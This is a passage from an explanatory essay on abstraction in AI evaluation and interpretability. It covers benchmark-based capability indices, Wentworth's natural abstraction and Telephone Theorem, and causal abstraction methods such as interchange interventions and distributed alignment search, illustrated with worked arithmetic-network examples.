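A single number can summarise many benchmarks only if they rank models in related ways. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall and 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. It was still 0.68 across categories, so a model that does well at one sort of task tends to do well at others. These correlations are the best evidence that the index summarises something real.

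The figure of 0.68 is also evidence that the index leaves something out, since it is well short of 1. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further patterns with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of scores along which models differ most. It found one large component, which the article calls general capability. A second component was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. Models with high values on this second component seemed to be "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math". Agentic tasks are ones in which a model acts over many steps.

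The index contains an idealisation as well as a summary, because its formula treats each model as having a single capability that drives every score. Consider four benchmarks with the same difficulty, slope and noise, two of them agentic and two mathematical. One model scores 80% on each agentic test and 40% on each mathematical one, and another does the reverse. The formula assigns both the same capability, just as the two ring roads had the same mean, but the difference between the models matters to a company that wants one to run its accounts for a week without supervision.

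Scores for separate fields keep more of the structure, as the cells in fluid dynamics do. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from an overall fit, then recalculates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, such as software engineering or mathematics. A customer can then see whether a model does better in that field than its general score suggests. The scores are still summaries, though, and Epoch AI warns against using them to judge long-term progress in a field.

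People also disagree about what a distance on the general scale means. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test. It says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves but that the scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that modelling assumptions determine the intervals. It compares this to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

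The formula largely supports the critic. On a given benchmark, each ten-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, about 2.2 for WeirdML, and the scale is linear in that sense. But Epoch AI could stretch the top half of the scale, adjust every benchmark's curve to match, and get the same predicted scores. The data therefore support the order of the models much better than the spacing between them.

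The same critic calls the tendency to score well on benchmarks a "funhouse mirror" of capability, and suspects that an apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the way people measure. Some benchmark questions do leak into training data, and some answer keys contain mistakes. The index can average out a fault in one benchmark, but a fault that raises scores on most benchmarks would look the same as a rise in capability.

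### A circuit as a selection

Researchers who look inside a network often search for a circuit, a small set of components that they say produces a particular behaviour. A circuit is a selection of features because it keeps certain units and the connections between them and drops the rest of the network.

Suppose researchers study the multiplication system that answered 308 for 17 × 24 and find that twelve of its 50,000 units appear to add the partial products. Some represent the digits in each column, others add them, and one should pass on the carried 1 but stays at zero. Researchers can use this circuit to explain the 308 and to predict answers that nobody has checked. For 19 × 25, the system has to add 95 and 380, which requires a carry, so they would expect 375 instead of the correct 475. For 13 × 12, it adds 26 and 130, which requires no carry, so they would expect the correct answer,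 156. They could not make these predictions from a capability score, however accurate it was.

But the circuit covers only the behaviour that the researchers chose to study. They can't use it to tell whether the system is better than last year's, or whether it can write a working program. Like the physicist who leaves out friction, they must also make an assumption about what they leave out. To calculate an answer from twelve units, they might assume that each of the other 49,988 stays at zero or at its average value. The circuit is wrong if those units affect the answer in ways the assumption doesn't account for.

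| Question about the system | General capability index | Circuit for adding partial products |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more capable overall than last year's system? | Yes, roughly | No |
| What should it score on a benchmark it hasn't taken? | Yes, if others have taken the benchmark | No |
| Why did it answer 308 for 17 × 24? | No | Yes, if the circuit is right |
| What will it answer for 19 × 25? | No | Yes, if the circuit is right |
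| Is it better at agentic tasks than at mathematics? | No | No |

*("Yes" means that the model can help answer the question.)*

### How to choose

To predict the effect of changing part of a system, a high-level model usually has to contain that part. The planner, for example, needed BC on the map to ask what closing it would do. The exception is a change that people have already made many times, because they can record its average effect without knowing how it comes about. This is often how doctors know that a drug works.

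A summary is more useful than a selection of features for comparing systems. Two networks with different designs may have no units in common, so a circuit found in one might have no counterpart in the other, but researchers can run both on the same benchmarks. A government that wants to follow AI progress over several years has little choice but to use some kind of score.

When neither of these settles the matter, it helps to imagine swapping two parts of the system. If two identical molecules in a container of gas swap speeds, the pressure and temperature stay the same, so a summary that ignores which molecule is which loses nothing relevant to them. If BC and DA swap driving times, the mean trip stays at 4.33 minutes but the effect of closing BC changes, so the mean is enough for a query about the average trip but not for one about closing BC. With an AI system, one can ask whether it would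 matter if the agentic and mathematical scores were swapped. It might not matter for a chart of general progress, but it would for a company about to let the system act on its own.

A selection also has to be small to be useful. If five units out of a thousand account for 90% of a behaviour, a researcher can keep just those five. But if all thousand contribute equally, any five account for only 0.5%. A summary may still work in that case if the contributions simply add up, as the energies of molecules do. If each unit contributes differently and its contribution depends on the other units, there may be no small model of either kind. The researcher will then have to ask an easier question or keep far more of the network than anyone can interpret.

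## Working out which details can be ignored

A researcher studying an unfamiliar system doesn't know which details she can safely ignore, unlike an engineer who uses the NAND rule instead of the physics and already knows that the exact voltages won't matter. The researcher could test each detail by running the low-level model with and without it for every query, but an abstraction is supposed to save her that work.

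Wentworth proposes keeping the information that matters to things far away and dropping the rest. He set this out in two 2020 posts, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* and *Public Static*.

### What a distant observer needs to know

Let X be the part of the system that someone wants to simplify, such as one region of a chip. Let Y be a far-away variable, meaning a quantity that X affects only through many intermediate steps, and let Z be the noisy variables in between. A summary f(X) can replace X if

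$$P[Y \mid X] = P[Y \mid f(X)]$$

for every Y outside X and Z. In other words, someone who knows everything about X and someone who knows only the summary make the same predictions about everything far away.

This gives Wentworth a source of queries that doesn't depend on the summary. Suppose a distant player wins money according to the total of the four dice. The total passes the test, but the silly remainder fails it, no matter how many questions about the remainder itself we can use it to answer.

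Wentworth's main example is typing "4+3" into a computer. X is the exact voltages in the part of the processor that adds, Z is the voltages in nearby components, and Y is what appears on the monitor. The summary is the numbers that go in and the number that comes out. Noise wipes out the other details within a few microns, so even someone who wants to predict the voltage behind a single pixel needs to know only that the output is 7.

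The word "every" makes the criterion stricter than this example suggests. The computer's fan is also far from the adder, and its speed depends on how much heat the chip gives off, which nobody can work out from the 7. A summary that met the criterion exactly would have to include something about power consumption. Most people can ignore power consumption, but only because they care about the screen and not the fan. Attackers can't always ignore it, since some have worked out secret encryption keys by measuring the power a chip draws. So the criterion reduces the freedom to choose queries but still leaves some.

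Wentworth's other example is an astronomer who predicts the sun's path and treats the other stars as points. X is the arrangement of matter inside a star, and the summary is its total mass, momentum and centre of mass. Almost nothing lies between the star and the sun, so noise isn't the main reason that the details stop mattering. The main reason is geometry. If half of a star's mass were at its near edge and half at its far edge, its pull on the sun would exceed that of a point by a fraction of roughly

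$$\frac{3r^2}{d^2}$$

where r is the star's radius and d is its distance. At a distance of ten radii this is 3%, which the astronomer could not ignore. For a star of the sun's size at the distance of the nearest one, about four light years, it is around $10^{-15}$. Passing comets and other things that the astronomer doesn't track disturb the sun by much more than that.

One of Wentworth's readers made a similar point about a brick wall. A person facing the wall can't see what is behind it, but it seems odd to blame noise when the wall is opaque. The reader thought this made no difference to the mathematics, which is right, because the criterion requires only that the two predictions agree. But the noise explanation needs correcting, because an intermediate step can destroy a detail either by adding randomness or by turning many different inputs into the same output. A NAND gate does both.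 It turns inputs of 0.01 V and 0.02 V into outputs that differ by far less than 0.01 V, and noise in the wire then hides the remaining difference.

Whether a detail matters can also depend on what else the observer knows. Suppose a circuit compares a bit A with a random bit K, outputting 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A distant observer who sees only the output learns nothing about A, because K is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the observer also gets a copy of K, then K no longer acts as noise, and the output and K together reveal A exactly. Wentworth's rule in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* is to average over everything nearby and keep whatever matters to the far-away variables taken together. Under this rule, the summary can omit A in the first case but not in the second.

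### Many parts at once

The same criterion works for a whole system of parts. Let $X^L_i$ be the low-level variables in part i, and let $X^H_i = f_i(X^L_i)$ be their summary. For any set S of parts that are all far from one another, Wentworth shows that

$$P[X^L_S, X^H_S] = P[X^H_S] \prod_{i \in S} P[X^L_i \mid X^H_i]$$

The symbol $\prod$ multiplies together one factor for each part in S. The first term on the right describes how the summaries depend on one another. Each factor in the product describes the details inside one part, given that part's own summary. Distant parts are therefore independent given their summaries.

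For two parts, the proof is short. It starts with

$$P[X^L_1, X^L_2] = P[X^L_1]\,P[X^L_2 \mid X^L_1] = P[X^L_1]\,P[X^L_2 \mid X^H_1]$$

where the first step is the definition of conditional probability and the second is the criterion. The low-level state of part 1 determines its summary, so $P[X^L_1]$ equals $P[X^H_1]\,P[X^L_1 \mid X^H_1]$. The criterion also holds in the other direction, which means that someone who knows the summary of part 2 learns nothing more about its details from part 1. So $P[X^L_2 \mid X^H_1]$ equals $P[X^H_2 \mid X^H_1]\,P[X^L_2 \mid X^H_2]$, and multiplying everything together gives the formula.

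Suppose two distant wires on a chip always carry the same bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A wire carrying 0 is at 0.01 V or 0.02 V, and a wire carrying 1 is at 0.97 V or 0.98 V, again with equal probability. The formula gives the probability that the first wire is at 0.97 V and the second at 0.98 V:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

If an engineer learns that the first wire is at 0.97 V, the probability that the second is at 0.98 V rises from 1/4 to 1/2. It would rise by the same amount if the first wire were at 0.98 V, so only the first wire's bit matters for predicting the second wire's voltage. Someone who treated the wires as unrelated would miss this rise and multiply 1/4 by 1/4, getting 1/16 for the probability that the first wire is at 0.97 V and the second is at 0.98 V.

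The formula can greatly reduce how many numbers an engineer needs. For ten distant regions, each with 1,000 possible low-level states and a one-bit summary, a complete table of joint probabilities would have $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ entries. With the formula, the engineer needs only 11,024 numbers, of which $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ are for the summaries and 1,000 are for each region.

The formula doesn't apply to parts that are close together, because they may affect each other's details. It can also fail for two wires on opposite edges of a chip. If a dip in the power supply lowers the voltage of both wires, the exact voltage of one helps predict the exact voltage of the other. The engineer must then add the supply voltage to the summaries or stop counting the wires as far apart.

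Encapsulation means hiding a component's details from the rest of a program, as with setPassword. *Public Static* treats this as the special case in which Z is empty, so the boundary is sharp and everything outside the component counts as far away. The factorisation also lets an engineer model distant regions of a chip separately, choosing either the full physics or zeros and ones for each.

A programmer sets up a software boundary deliberately, while a physical boundary holds only as well as the physics allows. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* brought up row hammer, a fault in memory chips. A program reads one row of cells so often that the charge in neighbouring rows changes and flips some of their bits, although the program never wrote to them. A programmer who reasons only about inputs and outputs could not predict this.

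### A bit passed down a line

Someone tosses a coin, writes 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and passes the bit down a line of people. Each person copies it but has a 10% chance of writing the wrong bit. After n steps, the copy differs from the original with probability

$$p_n = \frac{1 - 0.8^n}{2}$$

This is less than 10% times n for every n above 1, because a second error can undo the first. The mutual information between the copy and the original is the number of bits by which seeing the copy reduces a person's average uncertainty about the toss:

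$$I_n = 1 + p_n \log_2 p_n + (1 - p_n)\log_2(1 - p_n)$$

| Steps | Chance that the copy is wrong | Bits about the toss | Bits if everyone copies exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 | 1 |

Now suppose that people pass on two separate bits, one with a 10% chance of error at each step and one with none. X is the original pair, and Y is the pair that arrives ten steps later. Someone who knows X can guess the error-prone bit in Y with 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for someone who knows only the other bit. For most purposes, then, the summary can leave out the error-prone bit. If Y is only one step away, the accuracies are 90% and 50%, so the summary has to include both bits.

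Only unpredictable changes lose information. A person who always wrote the opposite bit would lose no information, because anyone who knew this could reverse it. In *The Telephone Theorem*, a 2021 post, Wentworth gives the example of measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The air is cooler than the toaster, but someone who knows by how much can correct for it. Random air currents also affect the measurement, and no one can correct for their effect because it is unpredictable.

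### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's theorem is about any Markov chain of messages $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$, in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the message just before it. Passing a message on can't add information about $M_0$, so the mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_n$ never rises as $n$ grows. It also can't fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, it approaches a limit. Once it is very close to that limit, it can fall only slightly at each later step. In the long run, the chain therefore passes on almost perfectly whatever information about $M_0$ it hasn't already lost.

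Wentworth adds that one message can hand on all its information about the start only if some function of it always equals some function of the next message:

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

He calls this a deterministic constraint. In the whispering game, players may garble every word but still pass on the message's length, which is then the constraint. For gas in a closed box, the constraints include the energy and the number of molecules.

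In a physical system, the "messages" are Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the influence between what is inside it and what is outside, like each successive layer of air around the toaster. One reader objected that lost information can come back in real conversations, because people can ask a speaker to repeat a word they misheard. This is true, but the speaker's memory is then a second route for the information, so a proper blanket would have to include that memory.

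The theorem appealed to Wentworth partly because it seemed to make the search easier. If a chair consists of 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each, a table of their joint probabilities needs $10^{100}$ entries. Finding quantities that stay equal from one layer to the next requires solving equations, which is still hard but much more practical.

Erik and colleagues later proved a precise version. For any Markov chain $X_0 \to X_1 \to \dots$ whose variables are either discrete or have ordinary probability densities, there are functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ such that

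- $P(X_0 \mid X_t) = P(X_0 \mid f_t(X_t))$ at every step t, and
- $f_t(X_t)$ converges in probability to some random variable $f_\infty$.

The second condition means that, as $t$ grows, the probability that $f_t(X_t)$ differs from $f_\infty$ by more than any chosen small distance shrinks to zero. The function they use is the observer's probability distribution for $X_0$ after seeing $X_t$. In the coin example, this is determined by the probability that the toss was heads, which is 0.9 or 0.1 after one step, 0.66 or 0.34 after five, and 0.55 or 0.45 after ten. It converges to 0.5, where the observer knows nothing about the toss. For the exactly copied bit, the probability is always 0 or 1.

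The proof of convergence uses the case of someone who already knows a late message and then sees an earlier one. The earlier message gives this person extra information about the start, equal to the drop in mutual information with the start from the earlier message to the later one. Far enough along the chain, that drop is arbitrarily small, so the two messages must give nearly the same probabilities for the start.

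A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* gave what they called an "uncharitable summary" of the mathematics. In this summary, the first condition is a tautology, since anyone who wants to predict the start of the chain from a late message needs to keep only the prediction. The second amounts to saying that a chain can't keep losing information forever. The commenter suspected that Wentworth wanted to replace the probability distributions with something more tangible, such as an average or a pressure, but had no idea how anyone would find such quantities in general.

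The commenter also noticed that the theorem gives a summary of the distant message that preserves information about the start, whereas abstraction calls for a summary of the start that predicts distant things. The two summaries are the same for an exactly copied bit, but the theorem doesn't establish this for other systems. This seems a fair criticism of the proof, although a result that is close to a tautology can still help researchers decide what to study.

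### What survives, and how much of it

Deterministic constraints don't have to hold exactly at any particular step. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, throwing away the old pieces each time. If every cut has a random error of about 1 mm, any one string will typically be off by 10 mm after 100 generations. But the average length of all the strings in a generation has a typical error of 0.71 mm in the first generation and 0.87 mm in the second, and this typical error never exceeds 1 mm. The averages of successive generations also get closer together, so the average carries information about the original indefinitely.

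Wentworth suspected that constraints which hold only in the limit always involve averaging of this sort. A line of increasingly careful copyists is a counterexample, though a contrived one. If the first person has a 10% chance of error and each person after that has half the previous person's chance, nobody copies perfectly, but about 0.33 bits of information about the toss survive no matter how long the line is.

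A more serious problem is that the surviving information may not be small. Wentworth wrote that the existence of much smaller summaries at a distance was now "basically proven" for most physical systems, apart from some details such as the dimension of the summary. Erik and colleagues replied that the theorem didn't address the size of the summary. For example, the theorem holds when computers pass on a file of 10,000 random bits without error, but all 10,000 bits survive and the only adequate summary is the whole file.

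Wentworth conceded the point. He said he had been a bit overexcited, and that his intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as more or less implying small summaries, which he said was arguably false in general. Small summaries are common in the physical world, but the evidence for that comes from examples like gases and stars.

The theorem also describes only what happens at infinite distance. Erik and colleagues give the example of a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has wiped out all information about it by the time it reaches another galaxy. The same is true of most things that people have words for, so a summary that kept only what survives in the limit would omit almost everything useful. Wentworth agreed that the theory needs a version for finite distances, and later said that developing one had turned out harder than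 he expected.

### Distance inside a neural network

*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* leaves open what counts as nearby. Nearby can mean close in space or time, or close in a graph that records which variables affect which. For someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles, physical distance works well. When planning which streets to take in Los Angeles, the driver can ignore the route out of San Francisco, except for its effect on the choice of highway and the rough time of arrival.

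The units of a neural network are not separated by distance in this way. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next, so each unit may affect the output within a few layers. A researcher studying the multiplication system might find that none of its 50,000 units is far from any other.

She could count layers instead. If each layer receives input only from the one before, the layers form a Markov chain, and information about the network's input cannot increase from one layer to the next. But a network has finitely many layers, and a trained one normally adds no noise as it calculates. Details disappear mainly when different activations lead to the same later value, as they do behind the brick wall.

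The unit that behaves like a NAND gate has activations of 2, 1 and 0. If the next layer replaces everything above 1 with 1, it removes the difference between 2 and 1. But if a connection also carries the original activation forward unchanged, the difference can persist through any number of layers. Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so early activations have a direct path to the end of the network.

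The researcher might hope that the other units will act as noise, since their activations vary from input to input and she isn't tracking them. This is risky, as the bits A and K illustrate. Averaged over K, the output contains no information about A, but a later layer that receives both the output and K can recover A completely. A detail can therefore look irrelevant to a researcher who watches only a few units, even though the network still uses it.

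Another option is to count only the network's final output as far away. This suits a researcher who wants to explain answers to multiplication problems, and it makes the criterion fairly easy to apply. But she is then choosing the queries again, because she has decided in advance that nothing else inside the network matters.

She also has to choose which variables to describe. Erik and colleagues illustrate the problem with two particles that are always on the same side of a central point, so anyone who knows one particle's position knows something about the other's. But an equally standard description in physics uses the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in their example those two numbers share no information. Similarly, one researcher studying a network might record two activations while another records their sum and difference, and the two researchers could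 disagree about what information the variables share.

Wentworth replied that in the physical world, local interactions strongly favour some ways of dividing a system over others. For example, nobody has reason to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant places. This is a good answer for gears and chairs, but a weaker one for a neural network, because each layer routinely mixes activations from the whole of the previous layer.

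Experiments could show how much this matters in practice, but little evidence from Wentworth's own has been published. By his account, calculating natural abstractions in the Game of Life basically failed, while a "local" version worked quite well in a network that generates images. He had not written up either experiment when Erik and colleagues published their review, and they considered the lack of major tests a worrying sign.

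## Testing an abstraction by changing the system

Someone trains a small neural network to add three digits, a, b and c, and it gets all 1,000 possible sums right. A researcher suspects that one of its units, which she calls U, holds a + b, and that the network then adds c. Her high-level model has two steps:

$$s = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = s + c$$

She checks this model on every input, and it predicts the network's output each time. But a colleague who thinks U holds b + c and the network adds a afterwards also predicts every output. So does anyone who thinks the network has memorised 1,000 answers. She can't tell from the outputs alone which of them has the mechanism right.

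Looking inside the network without changing it isn't enough either. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity such as a + b from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. To learn what U does, the researcher has to change its activation and see what follows. She can do this far more precisely than a neuroscientist can with a brain, because she can set any activation to any number.

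### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. In the researcher's model, the digits 2, 3 and 4 normally give s = 5 and an output of 9. If she sets s to 6, which researchers write as do(s = 6), the output becomes 10, but a and b remain 2 and 3.

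Setting a variable is different from observing it. If the digits are random and someone observes that s is 0, then a must be 0. If someone sets s to 0, a is as likely as before to be any digit:

$$P(a = 0 \mid s = 0) = 1, \qquad P(a = 0 \mid \text{do}(s = 0)) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

A causal model also needs a list of the interventions it covers. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. A person who can't reach the switch or cover the window can still remove the bulbs, so the list contains "first bulb off", "second bulb off" and "both off", but not "first bulb on". The list serves the same purpose as the set of queries in Wentworth's definition.

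### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues also stated the central condition of causal abstraction. Suppose someone changes a low-level system and wants to know the high-level result. They can make the change in the low-level model, work out what happens, and then apply the abstraction map. Or they can translate the change into a high-level intervention first and work out its effect in the high-level model. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if both routes give the same result for every intervention on the list:

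$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $L_i$ is the state of the low-level model after intervention $i$, $\tau$ is the abstraction map, $\omega$ is the rule that translates interventions, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the high-level model after the translated intervention. If chance plays a part, both sides of the equation are probability distributions. For a heated gas, one could change the motion of every molecule and then calculate the temperature and pressure, or reason about temperature and pressure from the start.

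Total cholesterol fails the condition. Some experiments found that diets which raised it increased heart disease, while others found that such diets reduced heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, and according to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease. In the high-level model, both diets are the same intervention, "raise the total", but in the low-level model they are different interventions with different results. In a population whose diets never changed, the total might still predict heart disease fairly well.

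*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that exact transformations are too permissive, because probabilities can hide a difference between two models. Suppose a device outputs 1 when a switch agrees with a hidden coin toss and 0 when it doesn't. The output is 1 half the time however the switch is set, so a model in which the switch does nothing gives the right probabilities under every intervention. Yet on any particular toss, flipping the switch would have changed the output. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, flipping the switch would also change the probabilities, and the model would get them wrong. Beckers and Halpern strengthen the condition so that a model can't satisfy it only because the probabilities were conveniently chosen.

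They also object to choosing $\omega$ freely, since an arbitrary pairing of interventions can hide essential differences. They instead derive $\omega$ from the abstraction map. A low-level intervention then counts as "set s to 6" only if the states it leaves possible map onto exactly the high-level states in which s is 6.

Some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a campaign shows advertisements to 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the high-level model replaces individual votes with the number of yes votes in each group. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but forcing the third voter to vote yes doesn't correspond to any setting of the group's total, because that total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

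Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and calculates each high-level variable from one group. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows some low-level variables to go unused and shows that every such map combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. Merging values can improve an explanation. For example, if a bird will peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked at a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

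### Swapping values between two inputs

The researcher now wants to carry out "set s to 6" in the three-digit network, but she doesn't know which activation of U stands for 6. She can get around this with an interchange intervention, which borrows the value from another input. She chooses a base input, (2,3,4), and a source input, (5,1,9), and proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the network on the source and records U's activation.
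2. She runs the network on the base, replaces U's activation with the recorded one, and lets the network finish.
3. She makes the same swap in her high-level model and compares the two outputs.

In the high-level model, s comes from the source and c from the base, so the output should be (5 + 1) + 4 = 10. If U instead holds b + c, the recorded activation stands for 1 + 9 = 10, and the network adds the base's first digit to get 12, so this one swap is enough to refute her hypothesis.

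A swap can distinguish two hypotheses only if they predict different outputs. Geiger and colleagues introduced the three-digit example in their 2021 paper, using the base (1,2,3) and the source (4,5,6). The hypothesis that U holds a + b predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a unit that held b + c would also give 12, from 1 + 5 + 6, so this pair can't distinguish the two. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the predicted and actual outputs to match for every pair of inputs.

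To see how often a false hypothesis gets lucky, let a, b and c be the base's digits and a′, b′ and c′ the source's. The researcher predicts a′ + b′ + c. If U holds b + c, the network outputs a + b′ + c′. The two are equal exactly when

$$a' - c' = a - c$$

Two random digits have a difference of d in 10 − |d| of the 100 possible cases. The chance that two such differences are equal is therefore

$$\sum_{d=-9}^{9}\left(\frac{10-|d|}{100}\right)^2 = \frac{10^2 + 2\,(9^2 + 8^2 + \dots + 1^2)}{10{,}000} = \frac{670}{10{,}000} = 6.7\%$$

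The same method gives the score of her hypothesis in some other cases:

| What U really holds | Output after the swap above | Ordinary sums she predicts correctly | Swaps she predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| b + c | 12 | 100% | 6.7% |
| a + b + c | 15 | 100% | 10% |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 | 100% | 6.7% |

The last column shows the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Ordinary accuracy is the special case where the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. An ordinary test covers only these 1,000 of the million possible swaps in the three-digit network.

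*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses much the same method to compare hypotheses about GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Each layer has five candidate hypotheses: the layer has added nothing yet, it has added one of the three possible pairs, or it has added all three numbers.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried swaps on a harder task. Two networks had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The sentences were full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, another early language model, got 88% right, while an older kind of network called an LSTM got 46%. The high-level model was a tree of logical steps that compares matching phrases and combines the results. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed this tree,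 while the LSTM showed no sign of it. This result is stronger evidence about how the BERT network solved the task than its 88% accuracy.

### Finding a quantity spread over many units

Networks often spread a quantity over many units and use the same units for other quantities. Suppose a second three-digit network has two units with the activations

$$h_1 = 0.8s - 0.6c, \qquad h_2 = 0.6s + 0.8c$$

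where s is still a + b, and that it calculates its output as 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which always equals s + c. The base (2,3,4) gives activations of 1.6 and 6.2, and the source (5,1,9) gives −0.6 and 10.8. If the researcher swaps the first unit, the output is 8.56. If she swaps the second, it is 15.44, and if she swaps both, it is 15. She never gets 10, so she might conclude that the network doesn't calculate a + b at all.

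The two units do contain s, but in rotated coordinates. She can recover it with

$$s = 0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2, \qquad c = -0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$$

She takes s = 6 from the source and c = 4 from the base, and converts them back to activations of 2.4 and 6.8. The network then outputs 10, as her hypothesis predicts.

Nobody could find the right rotation by hand among thousands of activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, in which a computer learns the rotation. "Alignment" here has nothing to do with human aims. The alignment map is the function that links activations to high-level variables. The search works like this:

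1. The researcher writes down a high-level model, picks one of its variables and a layer of the network, and decides how many dimensions, k, the variable may occupy there.
2. The computer starts with an arbitrary rotation R of the layer's activations.
3. It runs the network on a base and a source, rotates both sets of activations, copies k of the source's coordinates into the base, rotates back, and lets the network finish.
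4. It compares the output with the high-level model's answer for the same swap and adjusts R to make that answer more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. After many such pairs, the researcher freezes R and measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models handle pronouns, has a formula for the swap in step 3. For a single source, it comes to

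$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(\text{Proj}_0(R\,h_{\text{base}}) + \text{Proj}_1(R\,h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

where Proj₁ keeps the k coordinates that belong to the variable and sets the others to zero, while Proj₀ does the reverse.

The search can succeed where swaps of whole units fail. One network learned to tell whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no group of whole units that behaved like the variable "the first pair matches", but the algorithm fitted the network after a rotation.

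Choosing k in step 1 requires trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids this with Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to swap. The study applied it to Alpaca, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions about whether a price lies between two limits. According to Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, a simple model made of yes-or-no variables fitted Alpaca's activations and still fitted them when the inputs and context varied.

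A more recent search, for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic, went badly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of a language model, labelled SFT and Full, on pairs of problems that differed in whether a 1 carries into the tens or hundreds column. A suitable pair would be 2342 + 1413 = 3755 and 2347 + 1418 = 3765. Both answers end in 5, but only the second problem carries a 1 into the tens column. Replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change the answer from 3755 to 3765, with only the tens digit different.

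The researchers balanced the pairs so that each column and each direction of swap came up equally often. They ran the search from three random starting points, compared the results on one set of problems, and froze the best before testing it on others. For both versions, they chose layer 7, just before the model works out the target column. A swap counted as a success only if the model produced exactly the predicted answer:

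| Version of the model | Success on problems used to choose the rotation | Success on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Full | 9.4% | 12.5% |

All four figures are close to whole multiples of 1/64, so the sets of problems may have been small, and the differences between the versions may not mean much. But every score is very low. The searches did badly even on the problems used to choose between them, so a failure to generalize to new problems can't be the only problem. The result counts against the claim that layer 7 holds the carry in a form that a rotation can isolate. The model might still store the carry in several places, so that replacing one copy changes little, or in a form that the search can't find.

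### Exact and approximate matches

The matching condition is all or nothing, and a real network may miss it by a little. Suppose that in two more three-digit networks, U holds a + b except when both digits are 9. In the first network, U then stands for 17 instead of 18, and in the second it stands for 0. The hypothesis that U holds a + b fails whenever the source begins with two nines, which is 1% of swaps in either network:

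| What U holds | Swaps predicted correctly | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, but 17 for two nines | 99% | 0.01 | 1 |
| a + b, but 0 for two nines | 99% | 0.18 | 18 |
| b + c | 6.7% | 4.63 | 18 |

Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't distinguish the first two networks, but the difference would matter to someone who relied on their sums. The definition of an approximate match in *Causal Abstraction* requires three choices: how to measure the distance between two results, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the distances into one number. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest distance, which guarantees a limit on the distance for every intervention on the list. Interchange intervention accuracy counts each result as right or wrong and takes the average, so it depends on which inputs the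 researcher draws. If half of her sources began with two nines, the score for the first two networks would drop from 99% to 50%.

Wentworth relaxes the condition by changing which interventions it covers. In his notation, $X^L_T$ is the low-level state of some part T of a system, $f_T$ gives its summary, and $X^H_S$ is the summary of distant parts S. The strict condition is that

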